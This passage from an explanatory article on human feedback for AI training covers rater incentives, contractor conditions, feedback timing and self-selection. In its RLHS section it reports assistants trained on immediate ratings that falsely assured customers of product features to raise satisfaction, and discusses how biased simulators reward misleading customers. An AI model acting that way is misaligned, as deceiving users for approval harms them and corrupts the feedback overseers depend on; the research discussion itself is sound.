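Workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one, which fits this account well. But the averages imply that, among workers with this guarantee, those who got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't. The model doesn't predict that difference unless workers doubted the guarantee. Gratitude could also explain the difference, but in the picture task a surprise dollar worked no better than one that workers knew about in advance.

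The same reasoning may explain the conflict with Mason and Watts's results. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in those 2009 experiments had already given workers an idea of how much effort was enough, so higher pay didn't make them more anxious to satisfy the requester.

Bonuses for accuracy require a way to measure it, but developers collecting preferences usually have no answer key. They can instead reward agreement with other raters. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw in which penalizing disagreement was one of the two most effective schemes. The penalty added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. But a rater who knows Answer A is right and expects most people to choose B earns more by choosing B. The other effective scheme, the Bayesian truth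 serum, is designed to avoid this by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

The experiment found no measurable benefit from social or psychological incentives. Even so, *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends telling raters how much their work contributes to AI research. The recommendation relies on a 2011 study in which such appeals worked better than higher pay.

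None of these experiments involved comparing answers from an AI assistant. Ho and colleagues also assigned people to pay schemes at random, so that higher pay wouldn't attract different workers. That isolates the effect of money on effort, but a developer who raises pay will also change who applies, and the experiments can't measure how much that matters.

### How OpenAI changed its supervision of raters

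Two OpenAI projects on summarizing text, a year apart, show how much a developer can gain by managing raters more closely. The earlier one, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used freelancers supplied by Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers provided short written instructions and about 100 examples, and the freelancers picked the best of four summaries. Scale mixed in test questions on which its trusted labelers agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the researchers wanted ratings while the model was still training, so a poor worker's ratings could be used before Scale identified the worker.

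The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. Labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy, but their instructions didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers also looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the models learned to copy partly because hurried raters rewarded what they could check quickly, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

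For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings in large batches, which gave them time to check quality. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed on only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the main work, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours. The researchers fired those who performed worst.

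The agreement rates from the two projects are not directly comparable because random guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. A rough correction subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate, then divides the result by 100% minus the chance rate. A score of 0 then means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Project and task | Two researchers agree | Researcher and labeler agree | Corrected: two researchers | Corrected: researcher and labeler |
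|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, choosing the most positive text | 62% | 44% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 2019, choosing the best summary | 61% | 38% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 2020, choosing the better summary | 73% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, but the labelers went from well below that level to roughly the same level. The 2019 figure for summaries is uncertain because Ziegler and colleagues give 38% in their appendix and 46% in the main text, which is also the appendix's figure for agreement between two labelers. Even with the higher number, the corrected score would be only 0.28.

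The difference between 77% and 73% is within the margin of error, so the 2020 labelers were not necessarily better judges than the researchers. The labelers had also learned from the researchers' feedback and kept their jobs partly by agreeing with them, so their high agreement shows that they had picked up the researchers' standards, including any mistakes the researchers shared.

OpenAI changed the pay, training, timing and task design together, so it is unclear which change helped most. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the ratings of workers who agreed with the researchers less often, the reward model did not improve. Those ratings apparently still contained enough useful information to be worth keeping, which is one reason not to rely only on selecting workers.

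### Working conditions reported by contract raters

Commercial raters often describe having much less time and support than the 2020 labelers had. In September 2025, the Guardian published interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the article, reproduces it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025). One rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another said her employer first told her to put quality before quantity, then criticized her for spending an hour on a task and told her to "just get the numbers done".

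Some raters have even less time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* quotes a contractor on Google projects who checks facts all day with five minutes per task. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes four minutes, which leaves one minute for checking, compared with 11 under a 15-minute limit.

Shorter time limits save a lot of money. According to an employee-run survey in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, the company's generalist raters earn $17.47 an hour on average. At that wage, a 30-minute task costs $8.74 in labor, a 15-minute task $4.37 and a five-minute task $1.46.

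Google told the Guardian that these ratings are one of many sources of data it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, mistakes by these raters affect Google's measurements of its products and could influence training only indirectly, for example if Google used the measurements to decide which version of a model to develop further. The interviews don't show whether it does.

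*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also includes a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted from April to July 2025, and longer interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, ran the survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Both want better conditions for these workers. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The sample also includes content moderators and others who may never compare AI answers.

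In the survey, 69% of workers had an expected time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. About 83% said that at least once a month they got tasks they lacked adequate training for. These answers are good evidence that such problems exist, but not of how common they are among all raters.

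Several workers also described rules that make hourly pay work like a piece rate. A worker at Telus, another contractor, said that a three-hour video might come with only five minutes of paid time. If the worker spent ten minutes on it, five went unpaid. A former worker for Outlier, a data-work platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Under such rules, a rater who takes extra care loses pay, whereas OpenAI's 2020 project would have paid her for the extra time.

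The workers' testimony shows what some raters experience, but not how much their accuracy suffers. The experiments on time in the previous section suggest that having too little time makes ratings less accurate when the task needs reading or research. To measure the effect, a contractor could randomly give some raters 15 minutes and others 30 for the same tasks, then compare both groups' ratings with careful judgments of those tasks.

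Pressure can also make ratings look more reliable than they are. A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that raters who disagreed had to meet to settle the difference, and that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Hagendorff and Fabi raise the same concern about the 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion, because psychological studies have found that people in groups often conform without becoming more accurate.

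### Experts and non-experts

Paying for expertise makes the most difference when a rater needs specialist knowledge to tell whether an answer is correct. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) tested this with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. As with the accented speech, extra time did little for people who lacked the ability needed.

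Expertise gives a much smaller advantage on everyday material. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. The weakest labelers agreed with researchers on 65% of the hardest pairs, and the strongest agreed with them on 85% of the easiest. How close the two summaries were in quality seems to have mattered more than whether a researcher or a trained labeler judged them. Experts also disagree with each other about quality. In *GDPval*, professionals agreed on only 71% of comparisons within their own occupations.

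| Task | Experts | Non-experts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (*GPQA*) | 65% correct | 34% correct | 25% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% agreement among researchers | 77% agreement between trained labelers and researchers | 50% |

A developer therefore needs to match experts to the tasks that need them. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), citing TechCrunch, describes a change in the opposite direction. GlobalLogic's raters had been told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new instructions told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. One rater later told the Guardian that he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy despite knowing nothing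 about either subject.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is a reasonable defense if the company keeps those judgments separate from judgments of accuracy, which the notes would allow. If it combines them into one score, a well-presented wrong answer can outscore a correct one that is harder to read.

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that their knowledge gets used. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who include people with specialist knowledge, earn $21.85 an hour on average, 25% more than generalists. But a worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project had recruited specialists in biology and then given them the same work as everyone else. A business expert said that a non-expert had marked down their work, and that managers preferred getting more tasks from the expert to dealing with an appeal.

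### Raters who use language models

A piece rate gives workers a strong reason to let a language model answer for them. Someone who earns $0.50 per comparison and spends five minutes on each makes $6 an hour. If she pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice in one minute, she makes $30. An hourly wage removes most of this incentive, but a strict time limit partly restores it, because workers may not be able to finish within the paid time without the chatbot.

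In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% for a similar task. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made using them harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

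Both estimates are for writing tasks, and chatbot use may differ for comparisons. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot. But a choice leaves no text to examine, so a developer would find it harder to catch those who did.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. This is one worker's account, and nobody has measured the effect of this practice on ratings. Raters who check Gemini's answers with Gemini may approve its mistakes. If Gemini wrongly treated a 10% rise and a 10% cut as cancelling out, every rater who consulted it about the salary question could choose Answer B. Agreement rates would not reveal a mistake the raters shared.

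## Three kinds of delay: before the rating, before the consequences, before the training

Ratings from skilled, well-paid people can still distort training if they are given or used at the wrong time. Someone teaching a robot may press a button to rate one action after the robot has started the next. A user may rate an answer before she sees the consequences of relying on it. A developer may train a new assistant on ratings of an old one.

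### Matching a signal to an action

A delay of less than a second matters when a person rates a program while it acts. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method for this called TAMER. A trainer watches a program play a game and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The program learns to predict her signals and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. When she presses neither key, the program does not update its predictions, because she may have stopped paying attention.

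In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that people need at least 200 milliseconds to react, so each key press came after the program had started another action.

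TAMER therefore divides each signal among several recent actions. It starts with an assumed distribution f of the trainer's reaction times. An action that was on screen from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the key press gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that she was reacting to it:

$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the "good" key, worth +1, just as an action ends.

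| When the action was on screen | Share of credit | Signal predicted for it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms before the press | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 150–300 ms before | 0.25 | 0.2 | +0.20 |
| 300–450 ms before | 0.375 | 0.4 | +0.30 |
| 450–600 ms before | 0.375 | 0 | +0.30 |

The action in the second row gets only 0.25 because 100 of its 150 milliseconds fall inside the 400-millisecond window. The average of the predictions, weighted by these shares, is 0.2, so the signal of 1 is 0.8 higher than predicted. TAMER multiplies that error by each share to get the corrections, then scales them by a step size. One key press can credit the wrong action, but over many presses the actions that trainers like should get the most credit.

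The assumed delay has to fit the task. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling video game. Trainers tended to respond two to four seconds after the throw, apparently because they waited to see how many pins fell. A distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds, gives only about 1% of the credit to actions two to four seconds before the feedback. A flat distribution stretching to four seconds gives those actions just over half, and programs trained with it played better, though only nine trainers used one distribution and eight the other. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which uses people's spoken feedback, still uses a distribution that gives older actions almost no credit, which suits trainers who react at once but not those who wait for a result.

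A thumbs button on an AI assistant avoids most of this problem because each click is attached to a particular answer. Follow-up messages have no such link, so if an assistant edits twenty files and the user then writes "this is broken", the developer has to work out which edit she means.

### How signals change as the learner improves

TAMER treats a signal as a judgment of the action alone, but trainers also consider how the learner behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest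 permitted route. In the last round, every dog took the detour.

Participants scored the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 after the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good one. Participants mildly praised the step if it improved on what they had seen, and punished it otherwise. The difference between the two negative averages could be due to chance.

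MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such signals resemble the advantage function of reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −5 for the good dog. Yet participants gave the alright dog's step the lowest average score. The advantage function explains why people can punish an action they once praised, but not why they punished a dog for failing to improve.

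The researchers built these changing standards into a method called COACH, which uses each signal directly to make recent actions more or less likely. TAMER instead learns to predict the signal, so it can lower its score for a correct action when a trainer becomes less generous. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball. Later, with both a ball and a cylinder in view, the robot correctly stayed still and got a single reward. That was less than TAMER had predicted, so the method lowered its score for staying, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

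COACH handles reaction time more simply than TAMER. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each signal to the action six steps earlier and gave less and less credit to the actions before it. For ordinary signals, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. A special +4 signal, whose credit took nearly four minutes to halve, let the trainer reward a long sequence of actions at once. The robot learned all five behaviors in less than two minutes each with COACH, but only three of them with TAMER. One of the researchers did the training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

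If users of AI assistants also judge answers against what they are used to, their thumbs-up rate could stay flat while the assistant improves. Comparisons are less affected because a rater judges both answers by the standard she has that day.

### Foresight and hindsight value

TAMER leaves the trainer to work out an action's long-term effects, so the program doesn't have to. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer can foresee these effects and respond within moments, and they left tasks with delayed results for later work. Answers to many of the questions people ask an AI assistant also have delayed results. A user who reads in Answer B that her salary is still £30,000 may be pleased with the answer until her pay comes in £25 a month lower than she expected.

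Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this difference with two quantities. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects right after talking to the assistant. Hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts for her:

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

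Here s is the state of the world and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU is the total benefit she would get on average in state s if she acted as someone in state of mind z would, with later benefits counting for less. The formulas differ only in where the beliefs about the world come from: the first uses her own beliefs, b, which the conversation has shaped, while the second takes them from a simulator, P^W, that is not given the conversation.

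Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and buys one because a chatbot assured her it has this. She is 90% sure that it does, while a simulator with better information estimates the chance at 20%. If a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.8, based on her estimate, and a hindsight value of −0.6, based on the simulator's. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by sounding more certain, but it has to change what she buys to raise the hindsight value.

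Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight gives a better estimate of which of two assistants is more useful. If a person sees N further steps of what follows, the estimated difference in utility is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r is the benefit at each step. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error can be as large as 9 with no further steps, 3.1 with ten, and 0.05 with fifty. The result is for a person who sees what really follows, so it doesn't settle what happens when a simulator gets the outcome wrong.

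### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes and used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of human raters during training. It also played the customers, and two smaller Llama models served as the assistants.

The assistants gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each simulated customer had three options, described by a price and eight features, which the assistant could see but the customer had to ask about. In each comparison, the customer talked to two assistants, made a choice and said which assistant's service she preferred. She gave this rating either straight after the conversation (immediate rating) or after learning whether her choice met her requirement (hindsight rating). The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons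 for each of the three tasks, plus 1,000 for validation.

They measured utility separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something without the required feature scored −1. If the purchase was suitable, her score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if she required 8K resolution and the two televisions that had it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

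With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The table gives the final results for one of the assistants, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task.

| Training method | Basis of the ratings | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
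| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no customer could score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, an assistant trained on immediate ratings assured a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product information didn't specify the resolution. The other tasks showed the same pattern, with higher satisfaction and lower utility under immediate ratings, and higher utility under hindsight ratings.

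### People's ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants read answers the assistants had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

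| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer relying on the first row would have treated the assistants as equally good. The two groups had different experiences only once they knew what they had bought.

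The purchases were imaginary, and participants learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. The study therefore measures how much one missing fact changes a rating, not how people's views develop over weeks of owning a product. The requirement was also absolute and easy to check, whereas the results of career or medical advice may stay unclear for years.

In a separate study, the researchers checked whether the language model was a fair substitute for human raters. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two assistants, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it in all ten.

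### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes remove the assistant's incentive to distort people's expectations, even if the simulator makes mistakes. The assistant's answer can't influence those mistakes, because the simulator isn't given the conversation. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, where a more convincing lie gets a higher score.

How much protection it gives depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a good outcome earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome at random in 10% of cases. Good advice then earns 0.9 on average and bad advice 0.1. With errors in 40% of cases, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the training signal is weaker but still favors good advice.

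Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K resolution. A customer who needs 8K and buys that brand will always see a good simulated outcome, so training rewards the assistant for selling it to her. The easiest way to sell it is to tell her it has 8K. The assistant therefore has a reason to mislead customers wherever the simulator is too optimistic, even though it has no reason to influence the simulator itself. As with raters, bias in a simulator teaches the assistant the wrong thing, while noise slows learning.

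The experiments tested a weaker simulator but not a deliberately biased one. When the researchers replaced the large model with the assistant's own smaller one, utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But whether a product has a listed feature is easy to simulate. Using the assistant's own model also risks repeating its mistakes, since an assistant that is wrong about a product may simulate a happy customer for the same reason.

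A simulator can also become less reliable during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used one model to make proposals and another to predict how well they would work, then checked the predictions by carrying out some of the proposals. Early on, a fixed predictor gave feedback about as good as one the researchers kept updating, but the fixed predictor's feedback got worse as the first model changed. The task was different from giving advice, but a simulator of customers could have the same problem if the assistant began to recommend things the simulator handles badly.

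Even an accurate simulator can leave out information the customer needs. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have learned that it did have adjustable racks, but not that she could have saved $180. The researchers also tested a version of hindsight that reveals all the information, which could have exposed this omission, but a real customer would seldom learn that much.

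### Early signals and the cost of waiting

Developers who can't wait for consequences can look for an early signal that predicts them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The signals included emoji reactions, written feedback and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Meta eventually used only continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions to help select training examples, because these performed most consistently. But trained annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward, since user signals were noisy despite heavy filtering.

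Meta tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of eight new versions increased both of its measures of engagement, by up to 8.8% for one and 19.4% for the other. This is good evidence that the overall process raised engagement, as Meta intended. It doesn't show that users were more satisfied, or that continued conversation predicts satisfaction months later. For an assistant that answers practical questions, continued conversation could even be a sign of a worse answer. A user who gets the right salary figure may have nothing more to ask, while one who spots a mistake has to write again.

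An early signal also needs testing on more than one model. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people's immediate satisfaction correlated with utility for the assistant trained on hindsight ratings, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. A developer who had checked the signal only on the first assistant would have trusted it for the second. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a related problem when it admitted that an update to ChatGPT had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

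To test an early signal, a developer could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant, record the signal, and ask the same users months later how satisfied they are. If the versions that do better on the signal also do better in the later survey, the signal is useful for choosing between versions. A correlation among the users of one version is weaker evidence, because cheerful people may click thumbs-up more often and report higher satisfaction later.

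Some of the original users will not answer the later survey, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 64% of buyers regret their purchase, as in the human study, but a month later 10% of them answer a survey, compared with 20% of satisfied buyers. Out of 100 buyers, about 14 reply, and 47% of those report regret. After waiting a month, the developer has fewer ratings, and self-selection makes them understate regret. Liang and colleagues avoided this loss by revealing the outcome in the same session.

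Waiting also means that ratings apply to an older model by the time training can use them. Meta released its eight versions between July 2024 and April 2025, or about one every five weeks. At that pace, a rating given three months after a conversation would apply to a model that Meta had already replaced at least twice.

### Ratings of an older model's answers

An accurate rating can be of little use by the time of training. Suppose an old assistant often got the salary question wrong, so raters mostly compared the correct figure, £29,700, with a wrong one, £30,000. A reward model trained on their choices learns to tell the right figure from the wrong one. But if a newer assistant always gets £29,700, and its answers differ only in how much of the calculation they show, the old ratings contain little information about which answer is better. If the correct answers in the old comparisons happened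 to be shorter, the reward model may favor short answers, even though the raters were only choosing the right figure.

In an early remedy described in 2022, Anthropic researchers updated their reward models and assistants about once a week with fresh human ratings. Each round of ratings then covered the kinds of answers that recent models were giving, including mistakes that older models hadn't made.

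In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) later measured what happens without fresh ratings in Amazon's translation service. They had many human corrections to translations by older systems and wanted to use them to improve a newer model. They treated each correction as the preferred answer and the original translation as the rejected one. Standard DPO made almost no difference. The share of passages that passed all seven quality checks fell by 0.4 percentage points for Hindi and 0.2 for Turkish, both well within the margin of error.

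The corrections were better than the translations they replaced, but often worse than what the new model could write. DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can do this by making the preferred answer more likely, which pulls the new model towards a worse translation.

Dhaipule and colleagues' alternative lowers the probability of both old translations, but lowers the rejected one's more. The model can then learn what the translator improved without copying the result. If the new model's own translation becomes less likely than it was before training, a second part of the method pushes its probability back up. A third part limits how far the model's choice of each word can drift. Together, the three parts raised the share of passages that passed every check by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. Professional translators who checked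 2,000 of the Hindi passages found a similar gain of 13.8 points.

The old corrections therefore still held useful information, mostly about style and fluency. For Hindi, the researchers had selected corrections that improved those qualities, and the share of passages that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points. They also didn't train a model on fresh corrections, so the results don't show how much a developer loses by using old corrections instead of collecting new ones.

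According to Nie and colleagues, Meta collects new judgments for each version of its model. The team samples recent conversations, has annotators judge answers, and retrains the reward models. It also rebuilds one of its training sets by having models answer users' recent messages and using the reward models to select good answers. This is cheaper than collecting new ratings and keeps the topics current, but the quality of the training set depends on how well the reward models judge the new answers.

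Across 15 versions, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Meta also changed its data, training methods and annotation questions along the way, so the drop wasn't due to fresh ratings alone. To isolate the effect of the ratings' age, a developer could train copies of the same assistant on equal numbers of ratings, some a week old and some six months old, from the same raters working under the same instructions.

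## Who chooses to rate, and how to correct for it

Recent ratings can still mislead a developer if they come only from people who chose to give them. This distortion, called self-selection, affects feedback from thumbs buttons, public comparison sites and users' follow-up messages. It also affects training when a developer uses clicks as a reward, as OpenAI did in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Who rates depends largely on how much effort rating takes. If giving feedback means writing a paragraph, most people will do it only if they feel strongly or have time to spare. Clicking a button is easier, so people with milder opinions also respond, but so do people who click before they finish reading the answer.

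### Costly participation

Economists have studied a similar problem in public meetings. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a group that must choose a policy. Each person has a favorite position and decides whether to attend, at a cost c. The outcome is a compromise among the people who attend, such as the average or median of their positions. A person attends only if her presence moves the outcome towards her position by enough to outweigh the cost.

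Suppose the outcome is the average, k people attend, and one of them has a position at distance d from that average. If she leaves, the average of the others is at distance dk/(k−1) from her. If she minds each point of distance equally, attending is worth the difference to her, so she attends only if

$$\frac{d}{k-1} \ge c.$$

For example, a company might invite its users to a meeting about how long an assistant's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users' opinions are spread evenly across the scale, and attending is as bad for each person as a 4-point move away from the length they want. With 12 people at the meeting, only those at least 44 points from the average gain by attending. The attendees are therefore about six people who want the shortest possible answers and six who want the longest. A fourteenth person would never gain by attending, whether the company has a thousand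 users or a million.

Halving the cost to 2 points roughly doubles attendance, to about 24. But everyone who attends is at least 46 points from the average, because there are enough users at both ends of the scale to account for the increase. In a large population, lowering the cost therefore makes the meeting bigger but not more moderate.

Costs also differ between people. Osborne and colleagues expect at least some of their results to hold even then, with attendance depending on how a person's cost compares with her distance from the compromise. In the 12-person meeting, someone with a free afternoon and a cost of 1 point would attend if she were just 11 points from the average. If people with free afternoons also tend to want longer answers, the outcome will favor length.

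When the compromise is the median, the outcome can also swing widely. Two camps of equal size produce a median halfway between them, but if one person happens to miss the meeting, the median jumps to the edge of the other camp. Osborne and colleagues describe fishing regulation in Rhode Island, where sport fishers wanted conservation and commercial fishers wanted larger catches. Sport fishers far outnumbered commercial fishers at one hearing, the reverse was true at the next, and the policy first favored conservation and then larger catches. A developer who changes an assistant in response to a few angry comments could get similar reversals.

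Francesco De Sinopoli and Giovanna Iannantuoni later found a mistake in the analysis of the median. In their reply, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) accepted that when an odd number of people attend, one of them can hold exactly the compromise position and so not be an extremist. A block of moderates still stays away in every equilibrium in which anyone attends, though it may lie on only one side of the compromise.

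Some evidence suggests that real meetings work this way. *Meetings with costly participation* (Turner and Weninger, 2005) studied companies that fished for clams off the US Atlantic coast. Companies that wanted extreme policies were much more likely to attend the meetings that set the rules. Larger companies and those based nearer the meetings also attended more, as expected if cost affects attendance. A working paper from the same project (Turner and Weninger, 2001) reported that participants' opinions did not represent those of the whole regulated population.

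The model only partly fits thumbs buttons. It explains why people with strong opinions are more likely to take part, but it also predicts that the number of participants stops growing as the population grows. A popular assistant gets clicks from far more than a dozen users, and none of them can expect one click among millions to change the product. They must have other reasons to click, such as annoyance, gratitude or habit. The model is a better guide to consulting a small user panel, where each participant can influence the result.

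### Online reviews

Reviews of hotels and products resemble thumbs ratings more closely, because a reviewer rates her own experience and has little influence over what the company does next. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) summarizes research showing that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post than those with moderate ones. The average posted rating can therefore differ from the average experience, and most customers, the "silent majority", post nothing.

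Self-selection also affects what a reviewer mentions. Zhu and colleagues note that people may report only the aspects that made the strongest impression. A guest kept awake by traffic may give a hotel one star without considering the breakfast. Similarly, a thumbs-down on an accurate answer may be about its tone, but a developer who sees only the click can't tell.

Some businesses respond by asking customers for reviews, as Yelp and Tripadvisor do by email. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that such requests can produce a more representative set of reviews, probably because a reminder lowers the effort for people who had nothing urgent to say. But the effect depends on whom the company asks. A hotel that emails randomly selected guests will reach people who had ordinary stays. If it asks only guests who praised the service at checkout, its ratings become less representative.

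Paying people for ratings can bring in customers who wouldn't otherwise bother, but Zhu and colleagues warn that financial and social incentives may introduce their own biases and are hard to offer on a large scale. For example, a guest who receives a voucher may feel that she owes the hotel a kind review. A developer can reduce this risk by paying the same amount for any rating and by hiding raters' names from the people whose work they judge, though neither step guarantees a careful answer.

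Osborne and colleagues describe how ancient Athens paid citizens to attend its assembly, which was open to all of them. In the fifth century BC, no more than about 6,000 of roughly 30,000 eligible citizens came. Aristotle wrote that absenteeism was common before the city introduced the payment, which was about a day's wage. It is unclear from the account whether the payment brought in more moderate citizens or just poorer ones.

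### How often users of AI products give feedback

Published response rates for AI products are low unless researchers asked particular people for feedback. The rates below are not directly comparable because some count single turns and others count whole conversations.

| Setting | Type of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's programming assistant (*Reading Between the Lines*) | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns; 2% of conversations |
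| The same assistant | A message with a positive or negative tone | About 8% of turns |
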